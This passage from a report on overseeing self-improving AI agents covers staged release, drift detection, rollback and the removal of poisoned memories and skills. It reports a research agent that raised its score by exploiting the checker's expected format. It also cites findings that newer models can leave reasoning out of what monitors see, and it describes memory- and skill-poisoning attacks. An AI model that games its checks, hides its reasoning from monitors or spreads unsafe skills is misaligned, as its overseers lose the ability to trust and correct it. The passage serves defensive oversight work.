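Exact solutions become impractical as the number of tasks grows, so the researchers approximate them by calculating how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. If both tasks need the person and have no other work left, the pair's cost is the smaller delay cost divided by $v$. For example, if the delay costs are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, the pair's cost is $1/0.5 = 2$. The policy adds up these costs for all pairs before deciding who should ask.

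On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum. It was 18% to 31% lower than the cost of simple rules such as always asking. Most of that reduction came from weighing search against asking for each agent separately, since a policy that did only this came within 1.24% of the optimum. Coordination between agents saved more as their number grew, from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

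The researchers also had language-model agents choose suppliers, with a script in place of the person. When searching was expensive and the person was rarely available, coordination saved 11.2% on average, though the result varied greatly across the ten sets of tasks. When searching was expensive but the person was always available, coordination saved nothing.

The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the person never tires, so it covers the delay that questions cause but not the drop in attention that Turan simulated. It also depends on a good estimate of how often the person is available, and in the worst case a wrong estimate raised the cost about 10% above the optimum. For the shop, the model is most useful for questions of fact, such as whether the warehouse has received a returned vase, because the refund agent can look for the record and draft its reply while it waits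 for an employee. It is less useful for approvals, because the agent can't replace the manager's permission with anything it finds in a search.

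## Detecting and undoing harm after a change is made

Some harmful changes will pass the gate and get the manager's approval. The damage then depends on how many customers they affect before someone notices, and on how much the shop can undo.

### Releasing a change in stages

In a staged release, the new version handles a small random share of requests while the old version handles the rest. Both run in the same season, with the same couriers and mix of customers, so a lasting difference between their results probably comes from the change. If the results are acceptable, the shop increases the new version's share.

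Suppose the shop handles 10,000 requests a month, and 3% of them normally lead to a dispute with the customer's bank. The plan for a new refund rule might be:

| Share on the new version | Duration | Widen if | Return to the old version if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A month, plus six weeks for disputes to arrive | Disputes are not clearly more frequent than under the old version | The agent reveals a customer's data, or refunds pass a daily cap |
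| 50% | The same | The same, with enough cases to detect a smaller rise | The same |
| 100% | Until the next change | | The same, or a monthly audit finds more wrong refunds |

The shop should write these conditions down before the trial, because a manager who hopes the change will work can find an excuse for a bad week. The conditions for stopping the trial can be more sensitive than those for widening it, since a false alarm only causes a delay. Each version also needs its own memory during the trial, or the old version will learn from the new one's records. The new version should stop learning during the trial, because otherwise the shop will release a different agent from the one it tested.

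The size of the trial determines what it can detect. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the dispute rates under the old and new versions, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ the numbers of requests. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the shop needs roughly

$$\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0} \le \frac{(p_1-p_0)^2}{7.84}.$$

In a 5% trial, $n_0 = 19\,n_1$. If the change doubles the dispute rate from 3% to 6%, the new version has to handle about 500 requests to detect this, which takes a month. If the rate rises only to 4%, it has to handle about 3,100, which takes more than six months. An even split would detect the smaller rise in a little over a month, but it would expose ten times as many customers to the new version at once.

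Rare harms are harder to find. If the new version gives away a customer's address once in 5,000 requests, the chance of seeing this at least once in a trial of 500 is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{5{,}000}\right)^{500} \approx 10\%.$$

The shop would need about 15,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, which would take two and a half years if the agent handled only 5% of the shop's requests. After full release, the agent handles that many in six weeks, so customers would probably discover the fault before the shop did. The shop therefore has to prevent such harms with fixed limits, such as software that stops the agent from reading other customers' records.

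Other harms appear only after the trial. Dishonest customers have little reason to exploit a rule that applies to one request in 20, but they may do so once it applies to everyone. A bad lesson can also go unused until a relevant request arrives. Chen and colleagues describe a test called SkillMisevo-Bench, in which 21 combinations of agent and learning method learned from a mixture of harmless and malicious tasks. All 21 stored unsafe skills, but only 15 did harm in a later, fresh session, so a short trial of the other six might have found nothing wrong.

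### Small losses that add up

The gate in Akhtyamov's credit-screening simulation lets a change break up to 0.5% of the cases its predecessor handled correctly. In the worst case, every change uses the whole allowance and none repairs earlier damage. After $n$ changes, the share of originally correct cases that the agent now gets wrong is

$$1 - 0.995^n,$$

which is about 9.5% for $n = 20$. The comparison with the original version that the FDA recommends prevents this. If the shop allowed a loss of at most 2% against a frozen copy of the original, the gate would reject the fifth change. The comparison with the previous version is still necessary, because a new version could match the original while losing everything the agent had learned since.

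Refusals can drift in the same way. Chen and colleagues propose putting a fixed set of safety questions to every version and measuring how far its decisions have moved from the original's:

$$BD_t = d\big(\mathbf{b}(A_0), \mathbf{b}(A_t)\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{b}(A_t)$ is the list of the agent's decisions at round $t$, and $d$ is a distance measure chosen in advance. If $d$ is the share of decisions that differ, and the refund agent now answers 6 of 200 questions differently, the drift is 3%. This number doesn't show whether the agent became safer or less safe, so an employee has to read the six changed answers.

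### The HarnessX failure

The telecoms experiment in *HarnessX*, from June 2026, shows how small losses can turn into a large one. A customer-service agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 first scored 89.5% for following the company's rules. The system then added a reminder to the agent's instructions in each of five consecutive rounds. The score reached 100% after the third reminder, then slipped to 94.7% by the fifth, as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. A sixth reminder lowered it to 80.7%.

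The AI reviewer had noticed that the five earlier edits were all the same kind. It approved the sixth anyway, because most predictions about which tasks the edits would fix had been correct and the regression check had recorded no damage. The system recovered two rounds later, after it replaced the reminders with a different kind of edit. An alarm tied to the best previous score would have prompted an investigation before the sixth edit, when the score was 94.7%.

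The usual remedy is *corpus-wide re-testing*, which replays every past case with all the current rules in force. This is more likely to reveal a conflict between a new rule and an older one than testing the new rule on a few cases, because it is more likely to include a case where both apply. But HarnessX already ran its full set of tasks every round, and the damage went undetected because a task counted as passed if either of two attempts succeeded.

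Running each task more times would reveal such a decline. Suppose the chance of success per attempt falls from 90% to 80% on each of 100 tasks. If the shop runs each task ten times and records the share of successful attempts, it will see a drop of about 10 points, with a standard error of 1.6 points. This takes five times as many runs, so the shop might do it once a month and use a smaller test for each change.

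Tayebati and colleagues also re-tested stored cases with all of an agent's self-written rules in force, but the re-test missed a decline. In one of the five runs they tracked over time, the agent's advantage over an ordinary agent fell from +0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Every rule had passed its own test. The re-test replayed only sessions stored after an earlier failure and looked for a drop of at least 0.05 in a single case, whereas this loss was smaller and spread over many tasks. The shop's collection should therefore include ordinary requests, and someone should track the average across cases as well as the individual results.

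Some conflicts have no good solution within one set of rules. In another HarnessX experiment, GPT-5.4 answered 103 research questions. With a single harness for all of them, its score peaked at 73.8% in the fourth round and fell to 49.5% by the 15th. The researchers then let the system create a separate variant whenever an edit helped on some questions and hurt on others, and sent each question to the variant that had done best on similar ones. The final score was 87.4%, which was also the peak. Both results come from the questions used to improve the agent, so the benefit might be smaller on new questions. Separate variants for fresh flowers and furniture could help the refund agent in the same way, though employees would have more versions to oversee.

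### Monitoring a changed agent

A rising score also needs investigation. In a third HarnessX experiment, an edit raised a research agent's score from 74.8% to 79.6%. When the system analyzed the agent's logs in the next round, it found that the edit had improved the agent's searches, but that some of the new passes came from exploiting the format the automatic checker expected. A later edit restricted the new tool to questions where a second search could confirm the answer.

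This kind of investigation often relies on the reasoning that an agent writes down as it works, which is becoming less reliable as a guide. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that some of the features that make oversight possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some have weakened faster than AISI expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), explains that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their working, and are better at leaving out particular reasoning when told to. The tests don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

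The refund agent could therefore develop a bad habit that isn't recorded in its notes. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) counts actions and outputs as evidence for monitoring too. After each change, the shop's employees can check the agent's actions and outputs against the order, courier and warehouse records.

### Why rollback may be incomplete

If the shop saved a copy of last month's agent, restoring it takes little time, but the bad lesson may survive elsewhere. By the time a manager objects to the late-parcel memory, the lesson may also be in a weekly summary, a skill that issues the refunds, and the memory of a second agent that answers emails. If the restored agent reads any of these, it can learn the lesson again.

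Chen and colleagues report two experiments that measured this kind of survival. In the SkillJack attack, 80% of the attacks that worked through a learned skill still worked after the researchers deleted the records behind it. EVOMAL tested coding agents that imitate existing skills when they write new ones. Eight planted malicious skills led to between 31 and 64 more, depending on the model, and deleting the original eight would have left the new ones in place. Both experiments involved deliberate attacks, but an accidental error can spread through the same copying.

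The shop also has to deal with what the agent did before the rollback. It can find the affected customers by replaying every request from that period under the restored version and listing the decisions that differ. It can then pay the customers it wrongly refused and apologise to them, but it can't undo the disclosure of an address.

### Tracing, quarantine and removal

Employees first trace the harmful act back to its cause. For a suspicious refund, the shop needs to know which memories and skills the agent used, and whether its prompt presented them as background or as instructions. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which poisoned shared memory looked like a fault in the model. A company that made this mistake might retrain the model and leave the poisoned memory in place. Once employees have found the cause, they trace forward to everything derived from it.

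Before deleting a suspect memory, skill or rule, the shop quarantines it by blocking the agent from using it and keeping a copy that employees can read. They need the text to recognise other copies of it. Anything derived from the suspect item should also stay out of use until somebody has checked it.

During removal, employees delete or correct each item on the list. They can't know whether the list is complete, but two separate searches give a rough idea. Suppose one employee follows recorded links from the bad memory and finds 20 derived items. Another searches by wording and finds 15, of which 12 are on the first list. Together they have found 23, and the standard estimate of the total is

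$$\frac{20 \times 15}{12} = 25,$$

so about two are probably missing. The estimate assumes that the two searches miss items independently. It will be too low if both tend to miss the same ones, such as a paraphrase with no recorded source. Chen and colleagues recommend that a repair report also name the places nobody could inspect, such as another company's systems.

### Re-testing once learning resumes

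A repaired agent may pass every test right after the repair and later relearn the fault. If customers still give five stars for undeserved refunds, and the agent still learns from those ratings, deleting the memory only delays the problem. Chen and colleagues therefore propose letting the agent learn for a fixed number of further rounds and then repeating the tests. If the fault returns, employees should check whether it came from a surviving copy of the memory or from new feedback, because the remedies differ.

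The tests for that fault should stay in the regular set, because an agent with a 5% chance of relearning the lesson in each round has about a 36% chance of going 20 rounds without relearning it.

Chen and colleagues' October 2026 survey found little evidence on repairing derived memories and skills. Of the 12 groups of published tests it compared, none directly tested whether a system could restore an earlier state or verify a deletion, and only two partly tested restoration. The best results it describes come from SafeEvolve, a method that rewrites unsafe skills, tracks what each skill leads to and retires the bad ones. With two ways of learning skills, SafeEvolve reduced harm carried into later sessions from 21.3% to 4.0% of tests. But success on legitimate tasks in those sessions also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%, so the repair also removed useful lessons. The researchers didn't test whether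 the repair reached every copy.

### Weights, memories and skills

| | Weights | Memories | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | A version log shows which update came before the harm, but not which training case caused it | A log shows which entries the agent retrieved | A log shows which skill ran, though its source may be unclear |
| Quarantine | Serve the previous weights | Block retrieval of the entry | Disable the skill |
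| Removal | Restore the saved weights and lose every later lesson | Delete the entry and its summaries | Delete the skill and any copies or imitations |
| What may survive | Memories and skills that the agent wrote while using the bad weights | Skills and rules based on the entry | Other skills that contain the same steps |
| Re-testing | Broad tests of the agent's whole behaviour | Requests that used to retrieve the entry | Known inputs, including for skills that work with it |

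Replacing a model's weights is easier than repairing them. Some developers store an update as an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that they can unload without changing the original model. Unloading it removes only what the model learned from that update, which is a reason to keep updates small and separate.

Finding every copy of a memory is difficult, and so is recognising a skill's procedure after the agent has rewritten the code. Both are easier if each memory and skill is already linked to its source, because an employee reconstructing those links after an incident has to guess from the wording.
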